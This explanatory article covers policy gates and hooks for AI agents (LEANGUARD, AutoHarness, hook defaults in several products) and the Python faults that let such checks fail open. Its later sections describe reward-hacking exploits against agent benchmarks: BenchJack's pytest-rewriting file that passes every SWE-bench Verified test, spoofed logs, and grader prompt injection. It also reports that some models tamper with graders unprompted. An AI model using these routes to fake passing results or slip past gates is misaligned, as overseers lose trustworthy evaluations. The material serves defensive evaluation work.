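| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Blackjack | 99.4% | 100% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Bandit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.21 |

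Some illegal moves remained in seven of the 16 games, although the paper's abstract claims that the code prevents them all. The language model may have suggested kinds of moves that never came up while it was writing the code.

Playing legal moves did not always earn a high reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Peg Jump, the reward more than doubled once most moves were legal. In Fifteen Puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, nearly all moves became legal, but the model still couldn't solve the puzzle. In Bandit, almost every move was legal from the start, and the reward fell by half, perhaps by chance. Across the 16 games, the average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745, slightly above the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 0.707.

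To get better moves as well as legal ones, Lou and colleagues had the model write code that plays the whole game, and scored each version by

H = 0 after an illegal move, otherwise H = 0.5 + 0.5r

where r is the game's reward. A version that plays legally but achieves nothing therefore scores 0.5. The resulting programs raised the reward in Fifteen Puzzle to 0.60 and the average to 0.870, though Blackjack stayed at 0.41.

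A shop can't easily copy this method. If its refund tool pays a 620-dollar refund that violates the policy, the tool reports success, so the model has no error to learn from. If the tool already rejects forbidden refunds, a learned gate would mainly save the agent some failed attempts. This matters more in a game, where an illegal move may lose the match.

### LEANGUARD: a proof over rules that people review

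Sankar and colleagues put people between the model's draft and the running gate. For LEANGUARD, a model drafts the rules in Lean from the policy text, people review and correct them, and the rules then stay fixed. The gate combines three kinds of rule with a test for errors:

allow ⇔ at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every relevant rule evaluates without error

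A Python check can allow a forbidden action when data is missing. Suppose a shop forbids refunds on orders marked as suspicious. A check that blocks refunds with `if order.get("suspicious")` allows the refund when the order has no `suspicious` field, because `.get` returns `None`, which Python treats as false. LEANGUARD treats missing data as an error and refuses the call.

Sankar and colleagues also define each rule's meaning in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They prove that their code returns true exactly when the history of events satisfies that definition. Lean checks the proof when the developers build the policy, so proof checking doesn't delay tool calls.

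On τ²-bench, agents without the gate carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Agents with the gate carried out none, which the design guarantees because the same rules decide which calls may run and which count as forbidden. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the gate refused calls without giving a reason, success fell to 68.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

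On the attack benchmark DTap, the restrictive policy that cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9% also blocked most useful work. It blocked little useful work on the telecom tasks, because they rarely require the agent to change anything. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. A shop whose agent has to issue refunds would need to allow some changes, and this experiment doesn't show how many attacks would then succeed.

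A model's judgment can still affect the verdict. LEANGUARD requires the customer to confirm certain actions on a separate screen. In the τ²-bench experiments, a language model simulated that screen by reading the conversation, and it sometimes recorded the wrong approval. In one case, the recorded approval didn't keep the customer's payment limit. The proof establishes that the gate requires a matching approval, but it doesn't establish that the customer gave that approval.

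### Three claims about correctness

"The check is correct" can mean three different things:

- The code matches the formal rule.
- The formal rule matches the policy document.
- The document matches what its owner wanted.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The first two claims were true of the shop's first refund limit, but the third was false if the owner meant 500 dollars per order. A proof about the code would not have revealed that problem.

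The systems provide different evidence for each claim:

| System | Code matches formal rule | Formal rule matches document | Document matches owner's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | People write the code for each condition; no proof | Repeated readings by a model; replay exposes some errors | Not addressed |
| VeriGuard | Proved, if Nagini succeeds | Model-written tests; the user must review the constraints | The user can settle ambiguities |
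| GuardAgent | No check before the code runs | Measured only by accuracy on benchmarks | Not addressed |
| ToolGuard | No separate formal rule | Tests compare the code with a model's reading of the document | Not addressed |
| AutoHarness | Tested against the game program, not proved | No policy document | Not addressed |
| LEANGUARD | Proved | People review the rules by hand | Not addressed |

Only VeriGuard and LEANGUARD offer proofs, and these show only that the code matches the formal rule. For a short gate, that is often the easiest part to get right, because a programmer can compare ten lines of Python with a precise rule in a few minutes. A proof is more useful for LEANGUARD's rules about sequences of events, where small mistakes in the code are harder to see.

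There is no comparable guarantee that a rule matches the document, because the document is in ordinary language. Hand review doesn't make the match exact either. Two of LEANGUARD's rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and they stopped 164 calls that its other rules would have allowed. LEANGUARD's Lean policy is also missing a rule against handing a customer to a human agent too early. Yu and colleagues found that NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks more than the sentence forbids.

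Someone has to ask the owner whether the document matches what they want. A model can help by finding questions to ask, as VeriGuard's model does when it looks for ambiguities. For the refund limit, a useful question would be whether the agent may refund 310 dollars twice on the same order. When no user is available, VeriGuard's model answers such questions itself, and the proof then applies to its guess about what the owner wanted.

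## How a Python check gives a wrong verdict without an error

A gate can have the right rule and still allow a forbidden refund without raising an error. Python may interpret the call in a way the programmer didn't expect, or the harness may do the same with the script's output. Even the ten-line refund gate has several such faults.

### Reading the call

A programmer who doesn't want the gate to crash when the amount is missing might write:

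```python
amount = args.get("amount", 0)
if amount > LIMIT:
    return "reject"
```

If the call has no amount, the Python gate uses 0 and allows the call. The refund tool may instead refund the whole order when the amount is missing, in which case the customer with order B42 gets 900 dollars. Google's sample gate for confidential files has the same fault. When the call has no `path` argument, the gate uses an empty path, which doesn't contain `/private/`, so it allows the call.

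The ten-line gate also mishandles NaN, the "not a number" value. The JSON standard doesn't allow NaN, but Python's *json* module accepts it by default, according to its documentation.

```python
amount = float("nan")    # what Python makes of {"amount": NaN}
if amount > LIMIT:       # false
    return "reject"
```

Python's *Clarified comparisons between NaN and number in reference documentation*, a revision of the language reference, explains that any ordered comparison between a number and NaN is false. The NaN amount therefore passes both of the gate's tests. If the tool then adds it to the order's `refunded` total, the total also becomes NaN, and the test against `paid` never rejects another refund on that order.

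Equality works differently. Gamble (2019), in *Incorrect description of != involving NaN operands*, pointed out an error in the reference itself, which gave `x != x` as false for NaN when it is true. The refund grader uses `!=`, so it fails an order whose `refunded` field is NaN. But a developer who wants to allow for rounding might replace that line with this one:

```python
if abs(order["refunded"] - 120) > 0.01:
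    return "fail"
```

Now NaN passes. The repair is to test for the acceptable range and fail everything else, with `if not abs(order["refunded"] - 120) <= 0.01`.

JSON's `true` causes a similar problem. Python converts it to `True`, which counts as the number 1, so the gate treats `"amount": true` as a refund of one dollar. Checking that the amount is an integer with `isinstance(amount, int)` doesn't help, because `True` passes that check as well. Negative amounts also pass the gate, since −620 is not greater than 500. One function can replace the test against the limit and repair all of these faults:

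```python
def valid_amount(amount):
    return type(amount) in (int, float) and 0 < amount <= LIMIT
```

The gate should reject the call unless `valid_amount(args.get("amount"))` is true. The type test rejects `True` and a missing amount, which becomes `None`. The range test rejects NaN and negative numbers.

Rounding can make a check reject a valid action. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so a check that adds up refunds in dollars and compares the total with the order price allows a 10-cent refund on a 30-cent order, then rejects a refund of the remaining 20 cents. Storing every amount as a whole number of cents avoids this.

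A call can also contain the same field twice:

```python
text = '{"order_id": "B42", "amount": 620, "amount": 120}'
args = json.loads(text)    # amount is 120
```

Python keeps the last value and raises no error. The JSON standard leaves the treatment of repeated names open, so a payment service written in another language might keep the first value. If the harness sends that service the original text, the gate approves 120 dollars and the service pays 620. The harness should parse the call once and give the gate and the tool the same result. It can also refuse repeated names, using an option that lets the developer inspect every pair:

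```python
def no_duplicates(pairs):
    result = dict(pairs)
    if len(result) != len(pairs):
        raise ValueError("A name appears twice.")
    return result

args = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=no_duplicates)
```

### Matching text

Suppose the shop gives retail orders numbers like A17 and wholesale orders numbers like A17-W, and the agent may refund only retail orders. A programmer might test the number with a regular expression, a pattern that describes text:

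```python
if re.match(r"[A-Z][0-9]{2}", args["order_id"]):
    return "allow"
```

`re.match` only requires the text to begin with the pattern, so a check meant to accept A17 also accepts A17-W. `re.fullmatch` fixes this by requiring the whole text to match. Adding `$` to the end of the pattern also rejects A17-W, but it still accepts A17 followed by a line break.

The harness's own patterns have the same pitfall, and the rules vary by product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pattern `Edit.*` also matches a tool named `NotebookEdit`, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. The Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, requires the pattern to match the whole name, according to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*. Without a pattern, a hook in Claude Code runs for every tool, but in Microsoft's agent a hook meant to run before tool calls never runs.

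Text tests are weakest when the text is a command, because they check how the command is spelled rather than what it does. A sample gate from Google refuses any command that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. Microsoft warns that a list of forbidden strings catches only the spellings its author thought of, and gives `rm -r -f` as one that gets past it. For rules that must hold, Microsoft points developers to its controls on which tools an agent may use, and Anthropic recommends Claude Code's permission system.

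### Computing the verdict

Python has a short statement for conditions that should always hold, and it looks well suited to a gate:

```python
def gate(tool_name, args, state):
    assert valid_amount(args.get("amount"))
    return "allow"
```

A refund gate might use `assert` to check a condition before it reaches `return "allow"`. If the condition is false, `assert` raises an error and the function never returns "allow". But `assert` is a debugging aid, and Python generates no code for it when started with the optimisation option `-O`, according to an older edition of Python's language reference. Current versions behave the same way. With `-O`, the gate therefore allows every refund. Even without `-O`, the gate refuses the call only if the harness treats an error as a refusal. An ordinary `if` statement that returns "reject" works in both cases.

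A broad exception handler hides errors that would have revealed a fault:

```python
try:
    if args["amount"] > LIMT:
        return "reject"
except Exception:
    pass
return "allow"
```

The programmer has misspelt `LIMIT`, so Python raises an error at that line on every call. The handler discards the error, and the gate allows everything. A test with a legitimate refund of 120 dollars wouldn't reveal the problem, because the gate correctly allows it. The handler should record the error and return "reject".

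A missing `return` has a similar effect:

```python
def too_large(amount):
    amount > LIMIT

if too_large(args["amount"]):
    return "reject"
```

If a check function makes a comparison but doesn't return the result, Python returns `None`. `None` counts as false in a condition, as note.nkmk.me's *How to Use all() and any() in Python* notes from the official documentation, so a gate that rejects calls only when the check returns true never rejects anything. The gate itself can also return `None` if one path through it has no `return`. A harness that blocks a call only when the verdict equals "reject" will then run it, so the harness should run the tool only when the verdict equals "allow".

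The last of these slips involves an empty list. Suppose the refund tool also takes a list of the items being refunded, and the warehouse must have received all of them:

```python
if all(item in order["returned"] for item in args["items"]):
    return "allow"
```

If the agent sends an amount of 120 dollars with an empty list of items, the gate allows the refund, although the customer has returned nothing. The official description of `all`, which Schiessl, in *The Built-In all() Function*, quotes, states that it returns `True` when every element is true "(or if the iterable is empty)". In logic this is a sensible convention, since an empty list contains no item that breaks the rule. The gate needs a separate test that the list isn't empty:

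```python
if args["items"] and all(item in order["returned"] for item in args["items"]):
    return "allow"
```

### Test runs that test nothing

A grader that runs tests can make the same mistake when no test runs. Many Python projects use pytest, a program that finds and runs tests and then reports the outcome as an exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends:

```python
run = subprocess.run(["pytest", "tests"])
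return "pass" if run.returncode == 0 else "fail"
```

pytest returns 0 when no test has failed, and a skipped test doesn't count as a failure. Developers often mark tests to be skipped when something they need is missing, such as a test database. If the grading machine has no such database, pytest may skip every refund test and return 0, so the grader passes a patch that nobody has tested.

If pytest finds no tests at all, it returns 5, and this grader correctly reports a failure. A grader that searches the printed output would get it wrong:

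```python
return "fail" if "failed" in output else "pass"
```

When a test run finds no tests, it prints that no tests ran. That message doesn't contain the word "failed", so a grader that only searches for that word will pass the run. Checking the exit code may not catch the problem either, because Python's built-in test runner, `unittest`, returned 0 for an empty run before Python 3.12.

Pytest can also skip part of a test suite without reporting an error. By default, it collects only files named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`, so it ignores a file named `refund_tests.py`. If the tests in other files pass, it exits with code 0, which signals success.

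The fix is to look up each required test by name, as the SWE-bench grader does. However, the short version of that grader shown earlier returns "pass" if both lists are empty, so it should first check that they aren't empty.

### Exit codes and stray output

Hooks report to the harness through exit codes and printed text, and an author can easily use the wrong one. This Claude Code hook is supposed to refuse large refunds:

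```python
if not valid_amount(args.get("amount")):
    sys.exit("Refunds above 500 dollars need a manager.")
```

When a script passes a string to `sys.exit`, Python prints the string as an error message and exits with code 1. Programs conventionally use 1 to report failure, but in Claude Code only exit code 2 blocks a tool call. With exit code 1 and no further output, Claude Code shows the user a notice and continues with the call. To block the call, the script can print the message to the error stream and then call `sys.exit(2)`.

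A syntax error makes Python exit with code 1, and by Anthropic's account the call would then normally continue. A guide to hooks from The Prompt Shelf mistakenly says that exit code 1 blocks the call, and concludes that a syntax error in the script would block it too. If the script is missing, Python exits with code 2, which happens to block the call. But in Anthropic's example of a missing script for Node, which runs JavaScript, the call continues.

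A correct refusal can also get lost among other output:

```python
print("checking refund")      # left over from debugging
print(json.dumps(refusal))
```

Claude Code reads the output as a decision only if it consists of a single JSON object. If other text comes before the object, Claude Code treats all the output as plain text, finds no decision and continues. The setting `onFailure: "block"` makes a failed hook block the call, but it doesn't help here because plain text doesn't count as a failure. Sending debugging messages to the error stream keeps them out of the output that Claude Code checks for a decision.

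A script can also fail to block a tool because its verdict is worded wrongly. Google's harness runs the tool unless the decision is "deny", so the tool still runs if a script prints "reject" or "block". Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, ignores fields it doesn't recognise and defaults to "allow" if no decision is given, according to Mistral's *Hooks*. Misspelling the field name `decision` therefore turns a refusal into an approval. Vibe has a strict option for failed hooks, but it probably wouldn't catch this mistake, since the output is still a valid JSON object.

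In Microsoft's agent, a script that returns the permission decision "allow" approves the call and overrides the company's other policies on tools, including one that would have denied it. An author who means only that the script has no objection should have it return `{"ok": true}` instead. A refund gate that returned "allow" for every tool it doesn't check would override those policies for all calls to those tools.

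Some checks can reject an agent's answer only a limited number of times. Vibe can run a hook on the agent's final answer and send the agent back to try again, but after three retries in a turn it accepts the answer even if the hook still rejects it. Microsoft's agent has a similar default limit for final checks that use a language model. Without a limit, the agent might never finish, but the fact that it stopped doesn't prove that its answer passed.

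### What four products do when a check breaks

As of October 2026, the documentation for these four products describes the following defaults for a script that runs before a tool call. "Continues" means the broken hook doesn't stop the call, though a permission prompt or another rule still may.

| | Claude Code | Azure SRE Agent | Google's sandbox agent | Mistral Vibe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code 2 | refused | refused | continues | continues with a warning |
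| Exit code 1, no output | continues with a notice | continues | continues | continues with a warning |
| Timeout | continues | continues | continues | continues with a warning |
| Default time limit | 600 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Setting to refuse on failure | `onFailure: "block"` | `failMode: block` | none listed | `strict = true` |

All four fail open by default. The first row also shows why you can't safely reuse one product's script in another. A script that blocks a refund in Claude Code by exiting with code 2 would let the refund through in Google's agent, which treats any nonzero exit code as a crash and allows the action after a crash.

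Timeout defaults can differ even within one company. In an agent built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a timeout in a function registered as a hook blocks the call, but a timeout in a Claude Code hook script doesn't. Anthropic warns users not to rely on a stalled hook to block a call.

A script can fail closed by itself in many cases, even in a harness that fails open. For Google's harness, it could end like this:

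```python
try:
    verdict = decide(json.load(sys.stdin))
except Exception:
    verdict = {"decision": "deny", "reason": "The refund check failed."}
print(json.dumps(verdict))
```

This handler is as broad as the faulty one above, but it refuses the call. It covers errors that Python raises while the script runs. It doesn't cover a missing script or one that the harness stops for taking too long. For slow operations, such as a database query, the script can set its own time limit of a few seconds and refuse the call if the operation exceeds it.

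Putting the rule inside the tool avoids the problem. If `issue_refund` runs the comparison before it calls `pay_out`, any error in the comparison ends the function before the money leaves the account.

### Fail-open or fail-closed

Failing open was reasonable for Reddy and colleagues because they wanted to measure how the rules affected the agent, no real airline lost money, and the harness recorded each error. But failing open protects only against bugs that raise an error, so it didn't help with their baggage gate, which blocked legitimate calls without crashing.

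Google's reason is that a broken script or an unreachable logging server shouldn't stop an application. That is a good argument for hooks that only keep records, but it is less convincing for Google's sample `security-gate` hook, whose only purpose is to block certain commands. Microsoft recommends failing open for logging and failing closed for enforcing policy, because a crash in a policy check that fails open "silently removes the guardrail".

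A shop can estimate which default costs less. Let f be the share of forbidden calls among those on which the gate breaks. Failing closed is cheaper if

f × (cost of a forbidden call) > (1 − f) × (cost of refusing a legitimate call)

Suppose 10% of these calls are forbidden, a forbidden refund costs the shop 200 dollars on average, and a wrongly refused one costs 5 dollars of a manager's time. Failing open then costs 0.1 × 200 = 20 dollars per broken check, and failing closed costs 0.9 × 5 = 4.50 dollars. The two would cost the same if a forbidden refund cost 45 dollars on average. For a tool that only looks up delivery dates, a forbidden call may cost almost nothing, in which case failing open is cheaper.

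The estimate is probably too optimistic because it takes f from the gate's ordinary traffic. Gates tend to break on unusual input, and forbidden calls may be unusual more often than legitimate ones. An agent that keeps rewording a refused call may also eventually produce a version that crashes the gate.

Another reason to fail closed on refunds is that the shop notices the failure sooner. If someone moves the gate's script to another folder, a fail-open harness lets every forbidden refund through, and the customers who receive the money don't report it. A fail-closed harness stops all refunds, and the shop hears about it within the hour. A shop that can't accept this outage could send refunds to a manager while the gate is broken. A shop that fails open needs an alarm for gate errors, because a notice in the transcript is of little use when the agent works unattended.

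### Between the check and the action

A verdict can be correct when the gate returns it and wrong by the time the tool runs. Suppose the agent makes two refund calls of 200 dollars on order A17 at once, and the harness checks both before it runs either:

```python
# Both checks run while order["refunded"] is still 0.
if order["refunded"] + 200 > order["paid"]:    # 200 > 340 is false
    return "reject"
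```

The gate allows both calls, and the shop refunds 400 dollars on a 340-dollar order. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Running the gate again just before payment would shorten the gap without closing it. The repair is to have the database compare and update the total in one step:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 200
WHERE id = 'A17' AND refunded + 200 <= paid;
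```

The tool pays only if this statement changed a row. When the second call runs the statement, the total is already 200, so no row changes and the call gets an error. If the first call's payment then fails, the tool has to subtract the 200 from the total.

Waiting for a person to approve a refund leaves a much longer gap between the check and the refund. A manager may approve the 620-dollar refund for order B42 on Monday evening, after a colleague has refunded part of it by phone. The harness should check the order again after the approval and before the refund.

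A call's arguments can also change after a check approves them. In Vibe, a hook can replace the arguments, and a project's hooks run before the user's. If the project's gate approves 120 dollars and a later hook changes the amount to 620, Vibe checks that the new arguments have the right format, but Mistral doesn't say that the gate runs again. The gate should therefore run after every hook that can rewrite the call, or be part of the tool.

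Some gates read the conversation, for example to confirm that the agent has looked up an order before changing it. Claude Code gives each hook the location of a transcript file but writes that file with a delay, so the latest messages may be missing. The gate might then refuse a change because the lookup isn't in the file yet, or accept an agreement that the customer has just withdrawn. In Microsoft's agent, if several hooks run on the same event, only the first gets the transcript. It is safer for the harness to keep its own record of completed calls and pass that to the gate.

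### Tools, formats and websites that change

A gate can stop working without anyone editing it. The ten-line gate checks only `issue_refund`, so if a developer renames the tool to `create_refund`, the gate allows every refund. If the gate instead blocked every tool it had no rule for, the agent couldn't issue refunds after the rename until someone updated the gate.

Google's documentation includes a sample gate for confidential files that applies to `view_file` in the Python version but to `read_file` in the Java version. `read_file` isn't among the built-in tools that Google lists, so if the list is complete, the Java gate never runs.

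Moving a tool can also change its name. Claude Code users can add tools through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to other programs. If they bundle those tools in a plugin, the plugin's name becomes part of each tool's name, so a hook written for the old name no longer runs.

A new tool can let an agent take the same action without triggering a hook written for an older tool. Claude Code's Monitor tool can start shell commands, but hooks written for Bash, the ordinary command tool, did not cover those commands until version 2.1.314. Vibe runs background commands through a separate tool, and Mistral advises users to name both tools in the hook's pattern.

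Installing unrelated software can change whether a failed hook blocks a call. On Windows, if Claude Code can't find Git Bash, which comes with Git for Windows, a hook written for PowerShell blocks the call when it fails. Once someone installs Git for Windows, the same failure no longer blocks the call unless the hook sets `onFailure: "block"`.

A change in the format of a call can be harder to notice. Suppose the refund tool used to take amounts in cents, so the programmer set the limit to 50,000. A new version takes dollars:

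```python
LIMIT = 50_000    # cents
if args["amount"] > LIMIT:
    return "reject"
```

The gate now allows refunds of up to 50,000 dollars. The opposite change, from dollars to cents, would make it reject almost every refund, and the shop would notice within a day. Putting the unit in the argument's name helps, provided the gate also refuses calls whose arguments have unexpected names:

```python
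if set(args) != {"order_id", "amount_cents"}:
    return "reject"
```

When the tool's developer replaces `amount_cents` with `amount_dollars`, this gate refuses every refund until someone reviews the limit.

Checks that read websites depend on pages that other companies can redesign at any time, as happened to the 13 Chrome tasks in OSWorld. A refund gate might look at the carrier's tracking page to see whether a parcel has arrived:

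```python
if "Delivered" in page:
    return "reject"
return "allow"
```

If the carrier changes the wording to "Handed to recipient", the gate refunds parcels that customers have received. An error page or a login page would have the same effect, since neither contains the word the gate looks for. The gate should instead allow the refund only when the carrier reports the parcel as lost, preferably through a data service with a fixed list of status codes, and send every other answer to a manager.

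## Graders that rely on what the agent can change

An agent under test may be able to change what the grader reads, and a grading error can raise its score. A carrier that redesigns its tracking page, by contrast, isn't trying to mislead the shop's gate.

### Who reports the result

Suppose a coding agent has to repair `refundable`, a function in the shop's software that works out how much of an order the shop can still refund. For order A17, with 340 dollars paid and 120 refunded, it should return 220. As in SWE-bench, the harness adds the developers' hidden tests to the patched software. It does this in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Three steps then lead to the verdict:

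1. Inside the container, pytest loads the agent's code, calls `refundable(340, 120)` and compares the result with 220.
2. pytest writes the outcome of each test to a log.
3. The grader, outside the container, reads the log and returns a verdict.

The agent can change more than the function, because its code runs in the same Python process as pytest. Code in a process can change almost anything else there, including how pytest compares two values and what pytest writes to the log.

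| | Who writes it | Can the agent's patch affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The function | The agent | Yes, as the task requires |
| The hidden test files | The developers | No, the harness restores them |
| Other files that pytest loads | The developers or the agent | Yes |
| The log | pytest, while it runs the agent's code | Yes |
| The verdict | The grader | Only through the log |

The log is therefore on the agent's side of the trust boundary. If a line in the log lists a test as passed, the grader can't determine whether the test or the agent's code wrote it. The log is only the agent's claim about its own work, like the note promising 620 dollars to the customer with order B42.

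SWE-bench Verified had this flaw. Its harness restored the developers' test files but kept any other file the agent had added, including a settings file that pytest loads automatically and that can contain code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, wrote a nine-line file of this kind that made pytest report every test as passed. It earned full marks on all 500 tasks without fixing a single bug. (This is a different team from the one behind AgentSpec.)

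A safer grader collects the program's output and makes the comparison itself:

```python
def grade(cases, run):
    if not cases:
        return "fail"
    for arguments, expected in cases:
        output = run(arguments)    # text from the agent's container
        if output != expected:
            return "fail"
    return "pass"
```

Here `run` sends 340 and 120 to the container and returns whatever text comes back. The expected answers never enter the container. Even if the agent's code takes over the whole container, it can only send back text, and the check passes only if that text is "220".

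The output has to be text because a Python object can override `==`. If the grader compared an object from the agent's code with 220, that code could determine the result. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a strict evaluator of this type to audit an ordinary pytest grader. The evaluator calls the function in a separate process, without pytest, and compares text. A program that exits early fails because it has returned no value.

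### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of agents cheating on benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes. Their paper, from May 2026, gives an example of each:

| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in one container |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena published 5,000 questions together with their answers |
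| Remote code execution | The grader runs the agent's data as code | AgentBench passed some answers to Python's `eval` |
| Prompt injection | The agent's text can act as instructions to a model that grades it | WebArena put answers into the grading model's prompt without marking where they began |
| Weak string matching | The grader compares text too loosely | WebArena accepted long replies that happened to contain the answer |
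| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader can skip a check | MLE-bench turned scoring errors into an empty score, which later steps didn't treat as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE read scores from a folder the agent could write to |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench gave a container administrator rights and control over other containers |

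The classes overlap. For instance, the SWE-bench log is an example of both isolation failure and trusting untrusted output. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws worse.

### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to search for these flaws automatically. It directs a coding agent (Claude Code in the audit) through three stages. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark grades its tasks and where the grader reads something the agent under test can influence. It then looks for each class of flaw, using tools that find risky code such as calls to `eval`. Finally, it writes and repeatedly improves an exploit, a program that gets the highest score it can without doing the tasks.

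The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and can't alter it beforehand. It may use only information and actions available to a model under test.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. In this table, a task counts as hackable if BenchJack got credit for it without doing the work. The last column gives the result of a second audit, after another coding agent had patched the flaws:

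| Benchmark | Kind of work | Hackable tasks at first | Hackable tasks after one round of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| SkillsBench | Coding | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
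| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| WebArena | Using websites | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |

The paper's overview lists only 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench, so the 241 may come from a different release.

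The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easily an agent could cheat on it, because one flaw that affects every task can be enough for a perfect score. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task. Isolation failures were less common than some other classes of flaw, but they tended to expose a whole benchmark. BenchJack also recorded flaws before trying to exploit them, so some of the 219 may be harmless in practice.

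These scores come from auditors who set out to cheat, so they don't measure how often models cheat. A score of 500 out of 500 means that the SWE-bench Verified grader would have accepted a false result on every task, not that any published score was false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that leading models use these exploits in normal runs, and that models might find some of them hard to construct. Some models do tamper with graders unprompted, but measuring how often requires a different experiment.

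At least one exploit also had an advantage that a real agent might lack. Scripted replies replaced the language model under test, and in WebArena the same script also answered for the grader's own model. An agent in an ordinary run couldn't supply the grading model's answers unless one service provided both models. The full 812 is therefore probably too high for a typical WebArena set-up, although the exploit needed this advantage only for tasks that a model graded.

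### Why one round of patches failed

The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the patched benchmarks. The share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks.

In Terminal-Bench, the agent has administrator rights in its container, and the tests later run in the same container. One patch made the harness print a secret random marker before and after the test results, so that the grader could ignore any text outside the markers. But the agent could still replace the program that ran the tests, and the replacement's false results then appeared between genuine markers.

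Other patches failed for similar reasons:

- SWE-bench Verified refused patches that touched certain settings files, but Python also runs code from ordinary files when the tests load them.
- SkillsBench deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so larger ones survived.
- FrontierSWE looked for an unaltered copy of Python before grading, but it looked in a container where the agent could have altered every copy.
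- NetArena restored the grader's own functions after running the agent's code. The grader also used a shared library, which the agent's code could still change.

Each patch protected some of the things the agent could change but not others. Protecting more of them would have made cheating harder, but the grader would still have been within the agent's reach. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need to be redesigned so that grading happens in a separate environment.

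Keeping what the grader relies on out of the agent's reach is reported to be the best single predictor of whether a patch held. MLE-bench is an exception. Its patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but 74 of 75 tasks were still hackable because the agent could reconstruct the answers from public competition data on the internet.

SWE-bench Pro's patch partly separated the grader from the agent. It made the agent's workspace read-only during the tests, cut off the network and moved the program that interprets the log outside the container. The new exploit no longer worked in the 465 tasks from projects not written in Python. In some of the Python projects, the agent's files could still affect what pytest wrote to the log, so the program outside the container correctly interpreted a log that was itself false.

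### Three rounds on four benchmarks

Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks where patching had worked best: AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld and WebArena. BenchJack attacked each benchmark, a coding agent patched the flaws it had exploited, and the cycle repeated. Within three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each benchmark were hackable, and none were in OSWorld or WebArena.

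In those two benchmarks, the grader already ran outside the environment the agent worked in, and most of the remaining problems after the first round were faulty rules. In the 29 hackable OSWorld tasks, the right response was to report that the task couldn't be done, and the grader accepted that response from an agent that had made no real attempt. In the 52 WebArena tasks, the right answer was a single number or a word such as "yes", and the grader accepted a reply that listed a thousand numbers and several such words. A developer can correct rules like these by editing the grader, and the agent can't undo the correction.

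When BenchJack reports zero hackable tasks, it has found no further exploit, but some may remain. A patch can also lower the number of hackable tasks by making them impossible to pass. One OSWorld patch gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own machine, which prevents cheating but also rejects correct solutions. To check whether patches cause false rejects, a developer would also have to run correct solutions through the patched graders.

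### The Agent-Eval Checklist

The audit also produced a list of 30 checks for people who build benchmarks. This list assumes that the agent may interfere, whereas the earlier checklist by Zhu and colleagues mainly concerns whether a pass means what it should when an agent works honestly.

| Group | Checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Run the grading code outside the agent's container |
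| Input handling | 4 | Never run the agent's text as code |
| Grading models | 5 | Mark clearly where the agent's text begins and ends |
| Scoring | 5 | Don't leave crashed tasks out of the total |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Confirm that an agent with empty replies scores zero on every task |
| Permissions | 5 | Allow network access only to the hosts a task needs |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Attack the whole process, from set-up to scoring |

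For every input the grader reads, the reviewer should ask what would happen if the agent controlled it. This check, from the last group, would have exposed most of the flaws in the audit. The refund grader described earlier reads the order's `refunded` field. If the agent can edit that field directly, a value of 120 doesn't show that the customer received any money, so the grader should read the payment provider's records instead.

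### A grader that expects tampering

*Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark whose graders treat the agent's code as hostile from the start. It has 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps, and each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it through four later versions.

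The benchmark runs on Harbor, a framework for testing agents. Since May 2026, Harbor (2026) has let a task's author run the grader in a separate container that receives only copied files. A grader run this way can't inspect programs that were running in the agent's container, so the agent has to save a file containing whatever the grader needs.

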